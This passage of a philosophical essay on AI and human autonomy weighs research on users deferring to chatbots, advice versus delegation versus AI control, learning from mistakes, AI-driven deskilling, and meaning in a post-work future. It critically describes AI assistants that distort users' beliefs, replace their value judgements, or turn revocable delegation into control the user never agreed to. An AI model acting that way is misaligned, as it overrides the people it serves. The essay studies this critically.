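People already ask AI assistants to make decisions that matter much more to them than a $2 investment. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 with Claude, an assistant made by Anthropic, where Sharma and McCain worked. To protect users' privacy, the researchers had language models read and rate the conversations. One model filtered out irrelevant ones, such as purely technical requests, and another rated the rest from none to severe. In tests, more than 95 per cent of its ratings were within one level of a human's.

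The researchers looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, replace her moral judgements with the AI's, or lead her to hand over actions and decisions that depended on her values. They called this "disempowerment potential" because they could seldom see what a user did afterwards.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which the AI might seriously distort someone's beliefs, made up 0.076 per cent of conversations. Sharma and colleagues calculate that, at this rate, a chatbot with a hundred million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations. Each of the other two kinds made up between 0.01 and 0.1 per cent. But about 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three kinds, compared with less than 1 per cent of those on software development.

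Some users asked an AI what to say at every step of a romance and sent its words almost unchanged. Clear signs that someone had acted against their own values appeared in only 0.018 per cent of conversations, though the true figure is probably higher, since people who regret a message may never tell the AI. In one group of about fifty such cases, users regretted messages they had sent to partners or relatives, and said things like "it wasn't me". Scanlon's idea of representative value would lead us to expect this loss. Marion's brother wouldn't learn what his sister thinks from an AI's reply, however good it was.

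To see whether users liked these conversations, the researchers examined a separate set of more than 500,000 that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential of any of the three kinds received a higher share of thumbs up than average. Ratings were well below average when users showed signs of having acted against their values, but above average when they showed signs of having adopted false beliefs. People may notice when a message didn't sound like them, but be pleased with a conversation that misled them because they haven't discovered the mistake.

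Only some users leave ratings, and they may have liked these conversations because the AI helped. Still, the pattern is a reason not to judge an AI by how satisfied people are when they hand over a decision. The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential also rose between late 2024 and late 2025, and the researchers couldn't establish why.

Sharma and colleagues don't regard deference as harmful in itself. They define a person as disempowered in a situation to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically her own, or her actions don't fit her values. Losing a skill counts only if it leads to one of these, so being unable to navigate by the stars doesn't disempower a driver who has GPS.

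By this definition, an AI could make all Marion's decisions without disempowering her, provided it told her the truth and acted on her real values. Mill would say she had still stopped exercising her own judgement. The researchers might reply that people have to discover their values for themselves, so an AI that made her value judgements for her could replace her values with its own. That danger is greatest when she hasn't made up her mind, as with the museum job.

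### Advice, delegation and control

Marion can hand over a decision to different degrees. She can take *advice* from the AI and decide for herself. She can make a *revocable delegation*, letting the AI decide while she can still check what it does and take the decision back. Or the AI can have *control*, where it decides and she can't, in practice, take the decision back.

Mill had no objection to advice. He thought ordinary people could be led to wise and noble things with their "eyes open", and that the wise had a right to point out the way but not to force anyone along it. An AI adviser that is never wrong complicates this, because Marion would be foolish to ignore it and her decisions could become a formality. She would still use her judgement if the AI explained its reasons and she thought about them. She would also have real choices wherever the right answer depended on what she wanted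 to express, as with her father's present.

Delegation that she can revoke works well for the boiler and the insurer, where she cares only about the result. It can also suit a painful decision that she has good reason not to want to make. But by Raz's conditions, she can take a decision back only if she can still make plans, has other options, and is free from manipulation by the AI. Someone who can cancel an arrangement at any time but no longer knows how she would manage without it is less free than the terms suggest.

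Control is much harder to justify. Conly's argument supports it for a few choices that defeat a person's own aims, and Marion's choice between the museum and the workshop isn't one of them.

In the direction version, Marion can still say no, but the AI makes its arrangements before she has thought about them. Dykstra and colleagues found that people are most willing to give up a choice at that stage, so her going along with the museum job is weak evidence that she wanted the AI to decide. If it had waited until she had made up her mind, she might have insisted on her own choice. After ten years she may also be out of practice at deciding, and the workshop may have another tenant. A delegation she could once have revoked would then have become control by the AI, which she never agreed to.

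An AI could prevent some of this by dealing with the boiler and asking her about the museum job before arranging anything. She might choose the same job the AI would have chosen for her and enjoy it just as much. But if someone at the museum asked why she had given up her workshop, she could give her own reasons. If the AI had decided, it could tell her its reasons, and they might be excellent, but they would not be reasons she had acted on.

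## Is it good for a person to be able to make mistakes?

Marion could have good reasons for taking the museum job and still be wrong about it. The AI in the direction version would have spared her the mistake. People who defend mistakes may be defending several things, though it seems odd to complain about being spared one. When Marion spoiled her first attempt at the cello, the failed joint itself did her no good, since she lost days of work. The lesson may have helped her, because her second attempt went better. She had also been free to try a method that might fail, and she could value that freedom even if she had learned nothing.

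She could learn the lesson without making the mistake if a teacher told her why the joint would fail. She could also be free to make mistakes and never make one.

### The dignity of risk

A well-known defence of the freedom to make mistakes comes from the care of disabled people. *The Dignity of Risk and the Mentally Retarded* (Perske, 1972), whose title uses the standard term of its day for people with intellectual disabilities, draws on visits to services in Sweden and Denmark. Perske, who ran an association for disabled children in Nebraska, thought that people who cared for disabled Americans had found clever ways to remove almost all risk from their lives, by limiting where they went, what work they did and whether they met the opposite sex. In Scandinavia he saw staff putting some of the risk back.

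In Stockholm, Bengt Nirje had set up clubs for students and young people with intellectual disabilities. Disabled members first had to learn to find their own way to the clubroom. Leaders might take them to a part of the city they had never seen and expect them to get home alone, or plan a day at an amusement park and then be "called away". In Örebro, Perske watched a nineteen-year-old with Down's syndrome work a punch press that could have crushed his hand. Deaf men in a nearby workshop ran heavy lathes. Their foreman said other workers can hear when a machine is about to break, so he taught these men to watch for it.

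Perske wanted disabled people to have a "fair and prudent share" of risk. He thought they developed by taking ordinary risks, and that overprotection left them unprepared for a world that isn't always safe. He also thought that removing all risk from people's lives lowered them in the eyes of others. Preventing people from taking risks also keeps others from seeing their courage. At one institution, two teenage residents asked to join the search for a lost ten-year-old and found him. The staff then realised that 75 other young residents could have helped too.

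Perske's evidence is limited to what he saw on the tour. He reports that most workers were as careful as their foremen expected, but he gives no injury figures and quotes the staff rather than the workers. His ideas have still lasted, and the Institute on Community Integration's *40 Big Ideas* connects them with the later movement for disabled people's self-determination.

Much of Perske's argument depends on comparing disabled people with everyone else. He stresses that the workshop risks were normal for Swedish and Danish industry. He objects that some local governments demanded an outside fire escape and special wiring in a house for disabled people, but not when a staff member moved his own family into the same house. The indignity came from being singled out, as it does when people lose a choice that has symbolic value in Scanlon's sense. An AI that protected everyone from bad decisions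 would therefore not insult Marion in this way. Perske's point about preparing people for danger would also matter less in a safer world.

English law now protects some of the freedom that Perske wanted. The *Mental Capacity Act 2005* requires others to assume that a person can make her own decisions unless someone establishes that she can't. Under section 1(4), nobody may treat a person as unable to decide "merely because he makes an unwise decision". In its notes on the Act, the government explains that people who can decide have a right to make "irrational or eccentric decisions".

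Suppose Marion's father refuses to move his bed downstairs, although he has fallen on the stairs twice. His doctor can't conclude from the refusal alone that he is unable to decide, but she can consider it along with other evidence, such as his having forgotten both falls. If he can't make the decision, other people must make it in his best interests and consider whether a less restrictive arrangement would work.

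The rule doesn't imply that sleeping upstairs is good for him. People may support it only because officials who could overrule every unwise choice would probably overrule too many.

### The right to do wrong

The philosopher Jeremy Waldron argued in "A Right to Do Wrong" (1981) that people can have a right to do things that are morally wrong, not just foolish. Wright (2009), in *Subjectivity and Fallibility in the Instrumental and Epistemic Defenses*, lists some of his examples, including a lottery winner who gives nothing to charity and a man who is rude in a railway carriage. Waldron thinks these people act wrongly but have a right not to be stopped. Wellman (2021), in *Do Legitimate States Have a Right to Do Wrong?*, denies that this right covers acts that violate other people's rights.

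As Wright explains, Waldron thinks rights protect whole areas of choice, such as what to say and which groups to join, because people decide what sort of person to be by making these choices. Some of the options will be wrong. Waldron argues that if we protected only the right options, people would have no real choice, and if we protected only morally neutral ones, their choices would be trivial. He doesn't argue that people learn from doing wrong.

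Wright replies that morally neutral choices can matter a great deal, as when someone becomes a philosopher instead of joining the family business. Bolinger (2017), in *Revisiting the right to do wrong*, similarly argues that people can shape their own characters without a right to do wrong, provided the permissible options differ enough. Marion's choice between the museum and her workshop supports them, since neither option is wrong, yet the choice may be the most important one she makes in her fifties. An AI could rule out every wrong option and still leave her a great deal to decide.

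Wright's own defence of the right relies on human weakness. People who interfere with someone for her own good often misunderstand her and tend to confuse her good with their own tastes. He therefore thinks general rights serve her better than letting others judge each case. He adds that an all-knowing and benevolent God might know exactly when to interfere. So, like Mill's argument about coats and boots, this defence is a good reason to distrust real AIs but gives Marion little help in the direction version.

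For some purposes, she might still need the freedom to do wrong. Her brother may value an apology partly because she could have gone on saying nothing. If an AI would have sent one for her by the end of the month anyway, he would learn less about her from her letter. But the apology has this value as long as she was able to stay silent, and the six years in which she did so added nothing to it.

### A trial year at the museum

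A person may also have to risk a mistake to find something out. Suppose Marion expects to work for ten more years and we can put numbers on how well each year goes for her. A year in the workshop is worth 6. A year in the museum job is worth 9 if the job suits her and 2 if it doesn't. She thinks there is a 40 per cent chance it will suit her.

A year at the museum is then worth 0.4 × 9 + 0.6 × 2 = 4.8 on average, which is less than a year in the workshop. If she had to choose permanently, she should stay where she is. But suppose she can try the museum for a year and come back if she dislikes it. After the trial she will know which job is better for her, so each of the remaining nine years will be worth 9 if the museum suits her and 6 if it doesn't, or 7.2 on average. Her expected total is 4.8 + 9 × 7.2 = 69.6.

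| What Marion does | Total if the museum suits her (40%) | Total if it doesn't (60%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays in the workshop | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Moves to the museum for good | 90 | 20 | 48 |
| Tries the museum for a year, then keeps the better job | 90 | 56 | 69.6 |
| Learns from a perfect predictor which job is better | 90 | 60 | 72 |

The trial goes badly 60 per cent of the time, leaving Marion with 56 instead of 60. She may well then call the move a mistake, but it was a good decision given what she knew. A good optimiser would recommend the trial, because an AI that kept her in the workshop to minimise mistakes of this kind would leave her 9.6 worse off on average.

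The trial is worthwhile only if she has time to use what she learns. With two working years left, trying the museum and staying put are equal, at 12 each, and the trial is better only if she has longer. She must also be able to come back. If another tenant takes the workshop while she is away, the trial becomes a permanent move, which is the worst plan in the table.

A perfect predictor would make the trial pointless because it could tell her at the start whether the museum would suit her. Her average would rise to 72, which is 2.4 higher than if she finds out for herself. She would never know at first hand what working at the museum is like, and an objective list theorist might count that as a loss. But she will never know what most jobs are like, and that doesn't seem to have harmed her much.

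### What people learn from being wrong

Marion would learn which job is better for her by spending a year at the museum. Other mistakes help people learn how to do things. The psychologist Janet Metcalfe reviewed research on such mistakes in "Learning from Errors" (2017). In a typical experiment, people guess an answer, get it wrong and then see the right one. They tend to remember the right answer better than people who only studied it. They are also especially likely to correct the mistakes they were most confident about, perhaps because surprise makes them pay attention.

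The benefit of making mistakes depends on finding out what the right answer was. Marion finds out when she works on a cello, because a bad joint opens again. She learns less from decisions about how to live, because she never sees how the life she turned down would have gone.

Tanmay Sinha and Manu Kapur (2021) combined 53 studies comparing students who tried to solve problems before their teacher explained a new idea with students who heard the explanation first. Those who tried first learned more, by 0.36 of a standard deviation, enough to move an average student to about the 64th percentile. The advantage was somewhat larger when teachers followed Kapur's method of "productive failure", in which they choose problems that students will probably get wrong and build the lesson on the failed attempts. But explaining first worked better for children between about seven and eleven.

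Both groups solved problems and received teaching, so these studies don't show that failure helps by itself. The failures also had only minor consequences. An AI could give Marion the same benefit by letting her practise a new method on scrap wood and telling her afterwards what went wrong, so it would have no reason to let her ruin a customer's cello.

### Practising with an AI that knows the answers

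An AI can also prevent this kind of learning by supplying the answers. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) tested this with nearly 1,000 high-school students practising mathematics. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48 per cent better on the practice problems than students without AI, but 17 per cent worse on a later test taken without the chatbot. A third group, whose chatbot gave hints and withheld the answers, did even better in practice and about as well on the test as the students without AI.

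In an experiment by Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin (2026), 52 programmers had to use an unfamiliar software library. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50 per cent on a later quiz, compared with 67 per cent for those without one. The programmers without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them alone, which Shen and Tamkin think helped them learn. Some programmers with the assistant also did well, mainly those who used it to understand the code as well as to write it.

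The difference can last for weeks. *The critical-thinking paradox in generative AI-integrated learning* (Lin and Al-Hada, 2026) describes a trial in which 120 undergraduates studied new material either with ChatGPT or by traditional methods. The reported statistics imply that only about 85 of them took the surprise test 45 days later. The ChatGPT group scored 57.5 per cent and the others 68.5 per cent, but the ChatGPT group had spent less time studying, which might explain much of the gap.

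A study by Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues (2025) attracted much more attention than its size justified. They recorded the brain activity of 54 people writing essays and found weaker connections between brain regions in those who used a chatbot. Some of these people still showed signs of lower engagement when they later wrote without it, but only 18 participants came back for that session. As Lin and Al-Hada point out, the results don't establish dependence or lasting harm. Weaker connections while using a chatbot don't show that a person's abilities have declined, just as using her legs less during a taxi ride doesn't show that they have weakened.

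People may also lose skills they already have. *Is AI making us stupid?* (Cash, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) discusses a study of doctors who look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. In the three months before they had an AI tool, the doctors found adenomas in about 28.4 per cent of patients. In the next three months they had the tool for only some patients, and they found adenomas in 22.4 per cent of the others. The doctors may have lost some of their skill, though a change in their patients or workload could also explain part of the drop.

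Cash and colleagues conclude that people who hand a task over to AI entirely will probably fail to learn the skill or gradually lose it. They are less worried about basic abilities such as working memory and attention. People who train these abilities usually get better at the training task and little else, so the abilities seem hard to change, and a lack of practice may not weaken them much.

That reasoning is plausible but not conclusive. Extra food won't make a well-fed child taller, but too little can stunt her growth. Cash and colleagues themselves mention that schooling is associated with modest improvements in basic abilities, and they leave open what decades of reliance on AI, or reliance from early childhood, would do.

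Whether losing a skill is bad for Marion depends on the skill. Fan, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *A metacognitive approach to learning and performance in human-AI interaction*, accept that handing over a task of little value can be a sensible use of limited attention. Marion could forget how to argue with an insurer and be no worse off. But a perfectionist would say that losing her repair skills would make her worse off, even if the machines never fail and every cello gets mended. She would also need those skills if she wanted to go back to repairing.

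Marion might not notice that she was losing her ability to make decisions. Fan and colleagues warn that people who work with a fluent AI can mistake its competence for their own. After years of reading the AI's clear reasons for everything it arranged, Marion might likewise feel sure that she could have thought of them herself, and discover otherwise only when she tried to make a decision herself again.

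### Misfortunes that lead somewhere

Suppose Marion tries the museum, has a miserable year and comes home. She might regard the year as wasted, or she might realise there that she misses having customers of her own, and run her workshop differently afterwards. The American philosopher David Velleman argues in *Well-Being and Time* that her life can go better in the second case even if she is equally well off at every moment in both.

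He is arguing against measuring how good a life is by adding up how good its moments are. Dorsey (2015), in *The Significance of a Life's Shape*, quotes an example of the problem from Larry Temkin. One life goes at levels of 10, 30, 50, 70 and then 90 over five periods of twenty years, and another goes through the same levels in reverse. Both add up to 250, but the life that improves seems better.

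Velleman thinks the order of events matters because later ones change the meaning of earlier ones. According to the National Humanities Center's *Narrative and Personal Good* (2010), this meaning affects how we can truthfully judge an event and which feelings about it are appropriate. Velleman compares two people who each have ten unhappy years of marriage followed by happiness. One divorces, marries someone else, and regards the first ten years as a dead loss. The other stays, and the troubled years become the foundation of a happy marriage. He thinks the second life may be better, though the two people are equally happy on any given day.

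Velleman applies the same idea to learning from misfortune. If a life's total well-being were all that mattered, someone urged to learn from a tragedy could reasonably say that she would rather read a book, since an equally valuable lesson from the book would make up for just as much of the loss. Velleman thinks a misfortune that teaches her something is "not just offset but redeemed", because it then has a place in her progress through life.

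Velleman considers the obvious objection that only the later good counts. If the bad year at the museum was a means to a better-run workshop, its value as a means is already included in the value of the workshop. He agrees that we can't count a means in addition to its end, because we would then have a reason to pursue all our goals by the longest possible route. He answers that the lesson improves the life by changing what the bad year meant.

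People who prefer adding up well-being over a life can reply that the life's story matters only if it changes how someone feels. A later chapter, also called *Well-Being and Time*, defends this view. Marion will probably feel better about a wasted year if she can see some point in it, and those feelings would count towards her total well-being.

Dorsey tests a similar explanation by comparing O. J. Simpson, who went from fame to prison, with an invented basketball coach whose life went from bad to good. Even if Simpson felt no pain about having once been better off, Dorsey thinks the coach's life would have something that Simpson's lacks. His judgement is reasonable, but it is hard to imagine a man who falls so far and doesn't mind, and some of our reaction may come from not quite believing that he doesn't. Dorsey also argues that the shape of a life can matter even if we judge the life by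 adding up how well its moments go, so accepting his judgement wouldn't settle the dispute in Velleman's favour.

Even if Velleman is right, an AI would have little reason to let misfortunes happen. He says that the harm of a misfortune someone learns from is "somehow cancelled", which at best leaves her as well off as if it had never happened. The troubled marriage in his example compares well with a divorce, but he doesn't compare it with a marriage that was happy all along. The shape of a life can't justify much misfortune either. If an AI raised every period of Temkin's improving life to 90, the total would rise from 250 to 450, and hardly anyone would refuse the extra 200 to keep a life that improves over time.

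Velleman's view counts more heavily against replacement. He describes a politician who struggles for years and then either wins an election or wins the lottery and retires. Both improve his wellbeing equally, but the election victory rewards his struggles, while the lottery makes them superfluous. An apprentice might have spent four years learning to close cracks when the machines arrive. He may be as comfortable as the lottery winner, but on Velleman's view those years now contribute less to his life than if he had gone on to use what he learned. Replacement threatens the value of Marion's earlier years at the bench less, because musicians have already played the instruments she mended.

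## Can a life have meaning when nothing needs the person's help?

Marion has mended instruments for most of her working life, and no machine can undo that. But she is fifty-three and may live another thirty years. In the replacement version of her life, nobody will need her help during those years, and she could reasonably wonder what they are for.

In his *Autobiography*, Mill describes asking himself a similar question at twenty. He had set out to reform the world and tied his happiness to that aim, partly because it was so distant that he could never fully achieve it. In the autumn of 1826 he asked himself whether he would be happy if all the changes he was working for happened at once. His answer was "No!", and he was depressed all winter. If reaching the goal wouldn't make him happy, he couldn't see why he should care about working towards it.

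Mill's answer is poor evidence that success makes people miserable. He was already in "a dull state of nerves", in which he no longer enjoyed ordinary pleasures, and someone in that mood might say no to anything. He blamed his education, which had trained him to analyse everything, a habit he thought had worn away his feelings.

Mill began to recover when he read the memoirs of the French writer Marmontel, who lost his father as a boy and resolved to be everything to his family. Mill cried over the scene and realised he could still feel. Nobody needed him more after he read the book than before, so his recovery doesn't show that he needed to be needed.

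Mill also feared that if the reformers succeeded and everyone was free and comfortable, life's pleasures might stop being pleasures, because struggle and privation would no longer sustain them. Wordsworth's poems cured him of this fear in 1828, because he found in them a pleasure in landscape and quiet reflection that didn't depend on struggle and that every improvement in people's lives would make richer. He also came to believe that aiming directly at happiness makes it harder to find, which Sidgwick later called the paradox of hedonism, and that people should aim instead at something like the good of others or an art they pursue for its own sake.

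Marion could still pursue an art. But Mill was a clerk at the East India Company and a busy campaigner when he discovered Wordsworth, so we can't tell from his experience whether poetry would be enough for someone with no useful work to do.

### Sisyphus gets what he wants

In Greek myth, the gods condemn Sisyphus to push a stone up a hill for ever, and each time it rolls back down. The American philosopher Richard Taylor (1967), in *The Meaning of Life*, uses him as an image of a meaningless existence. Taylor thinks Sisyphus's life is meaningless because nothing comes of what he does, not because the labour is hard. Sisyphus would be no better off with a pebble he could carry without effort.

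Taylor changes the story in two ways. In the first, the stones stay at the top and become part of a beautiful, lasting temple, so the labour has a point. In the second, the gods put a substance in Sisyphus's veins that makes him long to roll stones. He spends his days exactly as before, but now he will be doing what he wants for all eternity.

Taylor concludes that people find meaning in doing what their will is set on, whatever comes of it. At first he seems to prefer the version where Sisyphus builds a temple, as most readers will. But once the temple is finished, Sisyphus has nothing left to do except look at it for ever, which Taylor calls "infinite boredom". Taylor says migrating birds would likewise gain nothing from a cage with plenty of food, because "it is the doing that counts for them".

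In the replacement version, Marion is rather like the caged birds. On Taylor's account, the AI could fix this without freeing her, just by making her want the life she has, as the gods made Sisyphus want to roll his stone. Anyone who thought Marion had lost something when her desires shrank to fit her circumstances will think the same here.

Taylor may have later adopted a stricter standard for a meaningful life. In a later essay, *The Meaning of Life (III)*, he holds that only creative lives are meaningful, so a life spent compulsively rolling stones would not qualify. Marion's life still could, since Marion could design a new violin even if a machine could have designed a better one.

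### Loving something that deserves it

In *Meaning in Life and Why It Matters*, the philosopher Susan Wolf (2007) argues that meaning arises when people love things worth loving, like the temple, and actively engage with them. On this account, a person gets no meaning from happily smoking pot all day, because it isn't worth loving, or from valuable work that bores her, because she doesn't love it. Lecture notes on Wolf from MIT OpenCourseWare add that the person's projects must have some success.

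None of this requires anyone to need the person. Wolf's examples include practising the cello and keeping a garden free of weeds. She says people can engage with a valuable thing by honouring it, as well as by creating or protecting it. Marion could love old violins, play them and learn their history. If she never repaired one again, she would still have several other ways of engaging with them.

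In *Meaning in Life* (2013), Thaddeus Metz gives a more objective theory, on which a life gains meaning when a person directs her reason towards the good, the true and the beautiful, whether or not she loves what she is doing. On this theory, Einstein's physics would have made his life meaningful even if he had found it a chore.

Stevenson's *Asymmetric Welfarism about Meaning in Life* defends a stricter theory, on which a life has meaning to the extent that it makes others better off, less any harm it does them. Marion's love of violins would then add no meaning to her life unless someone else benefited from it. If her father and her customers would do just as well without her, her life has very little meaning on this theory, however much she enjoys it.

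### Is meaning part of a life going well?

Whether this matters to Marion's wellbeing depends on how meaning and wellbeing are related. Wolf treats meaning as a third kind of value, beside happiness and morality. She says she visits her brother in hospital out of love, not because an hour in a drab room is good for her or because she has a duty to go. But she also thinks we have reason to want meaning for ourselves and for the people we care about, and that recognising its value should change how we think about self-interest. So she separates meaning from happiness but doesn't place it wholly outside a person's good.

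Metz separates meaning from wellbeing more sharply. Hammerton illustrates Metz's view with two solitary people who spend their lives watching old sitcoms and eating junk food. One enjoys the snacks slightly more, so she is slightly better off, but her life is no more meaningful. Metz also argues that Van Gogh's fame after his death made his life more meaningful without making it better for him. Hammerton replies that if Van Gogh had wanted people to appreciate his paintings, a desire theorist would say the fame was good for him too. Bradley could still suspect, more narrowly, that "meaning" is just a name for the parts of wellbeing other than pleasure.

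Antti Kauppinen holds a similar view. He thinks that how well a life goes depends on its pleasures and its meaning, and he explains meaning in terms of worthwhile achievements that fit together into a good story. If he is right, Marion is worse off whenever the meaning she loses through replacement outweighs the pleasure she gains.

Hammerton thinks that wellbeing depends partly on the balance of goods in a life, as in Darwin's case, but proposes that meaning depends only on their total amount. Suppose Marion is replaced, gives up the bench and spends the time on friends, poetry and a little botany. She achieves less in total, so on this view her life has less meaning, but it might go better for her because it is less lopsided.

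On Stevenson's theory, her life could lose nearly all its meaning and still go as well for her as before. She might reasonably mind that loss. People often choose what they find meaningful over what is best for them, as parents do when they sit up all night with a sick child. Stevenson adds that people who find their lives meaningless can become depressed, which is bad for them on any theory of well-being. In that case the harm comes from their belief, and an AI could remove that belief without giving them anything useful to do.

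### Beyond plenty

People usually imagine utopia as a place where everyone has enough and nobody has to work. Even there, people would have practical reasons to do things. They would still have to exercise to get fit and study to learn Italian. In *Deep Utopia* (2024), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks what would happen if those reasons disappeared too. He calls this condition "post-instrumental", meaning that human effort no longer serves any practical purpose.

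In a review also titled *Deep Utopia*, Hammerton (2024) gives some of Bostrom's examples. Tiny machines would condition people's muscles while they slept, and an AI could add knowledge and skills directly to their brains. Bostrom calls the loss of work "shallow redundancy" and the loss of all practical reasons for effort "deep redundancy". Replacement falls somewhere between the two. Machines mend Marion's cellos, but she still has to practise to play one well.

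Bostrom thinks people could cope with shallow redundancy by developing a culture of leisure that teaches them to enjoy things like art, sport, food and conversation. Children and retired people already live without jobs, and few of us pity them for it. He also has several suggestions for deep redundancy. *Book Review*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, arranges them by how much purpose a person demands.

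Someone who doesn't demand meaning could have intense and varied pleasure. If pleasure alone seems like cheating, she could spend her time on art and science, with a mind altered to appreciate them more deeply. She could also enjoy small things that stay good however often she repeats them. Bostrom suggests that a person's 162,330th cup of tea may be as good as one she drank a century earlier. People who want a chance of failure could play sports or climb mountains, as climbers already do on peaks they could reach by helicopter.

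Bostrom proposes artificial purposes for people who will want to make a difference to somebody. For example, one person could pledge to be sad unless another climbs Everest, so that the climber has someone to save from sadness. *Book Review* calls this gimmicky. The criticism is somewhat fair because, as in Fehige's case of Kate and the red tree, creating a need just to meet it seems to leave everyone no better off than before.

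But many ordinary purposes also meet needs that people chose to create. Four friends who start a string quartet create a need for a cellist, and whoever fills the place has a reason to practise. That seems less silly than the Everest case, where the sadness exists only to create a need, because the friends wanted to play quartets anyway. An AI that wanted to give Marion a purpose would do better to introduce her to three people who want to play quartets.

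*Book Review* argues that even sport probably wouldn't survive. If scientists could predict from a lifter's genes and training exactly what she would lift next year, the contest would lose its interest. Even if that is right, she could still find the lifting itself interesting. Most people who run a marathon already know that they won't win and roughly how long they will take.

Metz's theory causes Bostrom more difficulty. As Hammerton explains, it requires a person to produce something of value, which nobody in a post-instrumental world can do. Bostrom answers that people there could still love and appreciate what is good, and he develops a theory on which this can be enough for meaning. Hammerton finds the theory plausible but complains that Bostrom doesn't defend it systematically against its rivals. Bostrom also suggests that great pleasure and beauty might make up for a shortage of meaning,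 but he doesn't say how to weigh them against meaning. Unless we are hedonists and count only the pleasure, we need to know this to decide whether the exchange is a good one.

### Games, care and paid work

John Danaher, in *Automation and Utopia* (2019), argues that paid work is bad for most people and that we should welcome its end. To deal with the achievement gap, he considers merging people with machines so that they can keep up, but prefers a life of games, in Suits's sense. The players would know that little depended on the result, but they could still plan, develop skills and show courage or generosity.

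Sebastian Knell and Markus Rüther doubt that games can supply meaning. They suppose that machines become "superefficient", doing jobs much faster and more reliably than people, as some already do, and that this ends most paid work. They then alter the myth of Sisyphus again, so that his stone rolls back a million times and stays at the top on the next attempt. He has a goal he can reach and an artificial obstacle to overcome, so he is playing something like a game, but his life hardly seems more meaningful.

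This is a good objection to the idea that difficulty and a finishing line are enough. It works less well against chess or football, which have opponents to outwit and moves that other people admire. Knell and Rüther also accept that games could help people flourish, and object only that flourishing is different from meaning. Their view of how well Marion's life would go for her is therefore closer to Danaher's than it first appears.

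They would rather share out part-time jobs in care and teaching, which they think machines can't fully take over because machines have no feelings. They also want to count understanding as a source of meaning, since following a symphony or a scientific theory takes mental activity. The jobs wouldn't help Marion much, because in the replacement version her father already has good company, though he might mind if it came from something that didn't care about him. Understanding is a better suggestion, because even if a machine explains a symphony to her, it can't understand it for her.

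Other critics think meaning depends on work itself. Agatonović (2025) argues that Bostrom overlooks an intrinsic connection between the two, because people have traditionally realised themselves through work. How plausible this is depends on what counts as work. Danaher takes it to mean using a skill in return for pay, but it would be odd if Marion's repairs lost their meaning whenever she wasn't paid for them. If work includes any serious effort towards an end, the connection is much more plausible, but then a person practising for a quartet is working, and Danaher's players may be too.

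In *Is artificial intelligence a threat to meaningful work and living?*, Scripter (2026) makes a narrower argument. He accepts that people can find meaning outside paid work, but denies that this always makes up for losing a job. A person's sense of what is worth doing develops from her own history and the society around her. Someone who has repaired violins for thirty years can't simply replace that with bridge, even if bridge is an excellent game. Scripter is writing about a period in which machines take many people's jobs while others keep theirs. His argument applies well to Marion, but much less to a child who grows up after the change and has no trade to lose.

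### Purposes that belong to one person

In a trivial sense, nobody can take over anything Marion does, since only Marion can go for Marion's walk. That gives her a purpose only if someone has a reason to care that she is the one who does it.

Wolf's examples of acting out of love differ in this respect. In one, she stays up all night sewing her daughter a butterfly costume because she wants the wings to stand out at a good angle in the next day's parade. A machine could make better wings in minutes. In another, she visits her brother in hospital, which no machine could do for her because he would want his sister to come. Marion's Thursdays combine the two. Her father can get a better dinner elsewhere, but if he wants to see his daughter, no other visitor will do. In that case, going gives her life some meaning even on Stevenson's strict theory, because it makes him better off.

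Marion has this purpose only as long as he wants her to come. The AI may be more patient than she is and know more about cricket, and after a few years he might not much mind whether she came. But the AI can't take her place with her brother, because she and he share a childhood and a six-year quarrel, and it can't forgive him on her behalf.

Even parenthood, which looks like the safest purpose because a baby needs so much, may not be secure. A tireless machine might provide most of what a baby needs, including food, comfort, teaching and care at night, better than an exhausted parent. A child probably also needs particular people who love her, but we don't know how much she would need them if a machine had cared for her well from birth. And having a child just to feel needed would be uncomfortably like making the Everest pledge, except that the child would never have agreed to it.

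Whether a person has to keep a promise themselves depends on what they promised. If Marion promised her mother that the family violin would stay in good repair, she can keep her word by letting a machine look after it. If she promised to play it every year on her mother's birthday, she has to play it herself. Bostrom gives a similar example of honouring a grandmother who wanted her descendants to remember her. Keeping promises like these won't fill thirty years, but a purpose can matter without taking up much time.

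### Boredom

The German philosopher Arthur Schopenhauer thought people swing between pain, when they lack what they want, and boredom, when they have it. In an 1851 essay, he imagined a land of ease where everything grew by itself, roasted birds flew about and lovers found each other without delay. He expected some of the inhabitants to die of boredom or hang themselves, and others to fight. In the end, he thought, they would cause themselves more suffering than nature causes us now.

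Schopenhauer had no such land to observe, and his prediction rests on the idea, which the minimalists share, that pleasure is only relief from some lack. Mill's pleasure in reading Wordsworth is evidence against that idea.

Bernard Williams made a more careful case in a 1973 essay about Elina Makropulos, a character in a play by Karel Čapek. An elixir has kept her at the age of forty-two for three hundred years. Everything now bores her, and she refuses another dose and dies. Williams thought people want to go on living because of what he called categorical desires, such as wanting to finish a book or see a child grow up. Wanting dinner, by contrast, matters only if one is going to be alive anyway. He argued that a person with a settled character would eventually run out of categorical desires in an endless life. If her character changed enough to give her new ones, she might have little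 reason to regard that future as hers.

Marion has perhaps thirty years left, so she won't run out of life's possibilities by living too long. But an AI that did everything she had hoped to do could use up her categorical desires much faster. It is hard to predict whether she would form new ones, and people tend to underestimate how many will come. While Mill was recovering, he tormented himself with the thought that an octave allows only a limited number of beautiful tunes and that composers must already have found most of them, but Brahms, jazz and the Beatles all came later.

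A simpler reply to Schopenhauer is that boredom is a form of suffering, because it is unpleasant and people mind it. An AI that removed Marion's suffering would have to remove her boredom too, by finding her something interesting to do or by stopping her from feeling bored while she did nothing.

Williams would have objected to the second method. He thought that boredom like Elina's was almost a way of perceiving how poor her relation to her surroundings had become. Dulling the boredom would leave that relation just as poor, much as an AI companion may ease a person's loneliness but leave them without friends. A hedonist will reply that once the boredom has gone, nothing bad is left. Anyone who disagrees has to say what Marion's life still lacks, and will probably mention friendship, achievement or meaning. Their objection is then to the loss of those things, and it would apply even if she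 were never bored.

### People who already live without work

Nobody has lived in a world where human effort was unnecessary, but many people have lived without jobs. *Work and Meaning in the Age of AI* (2023) reviews research on work and meaning and concludes that the relationship between them is far less clear than people commonly think. It varies a lot between workers and has changed over time.

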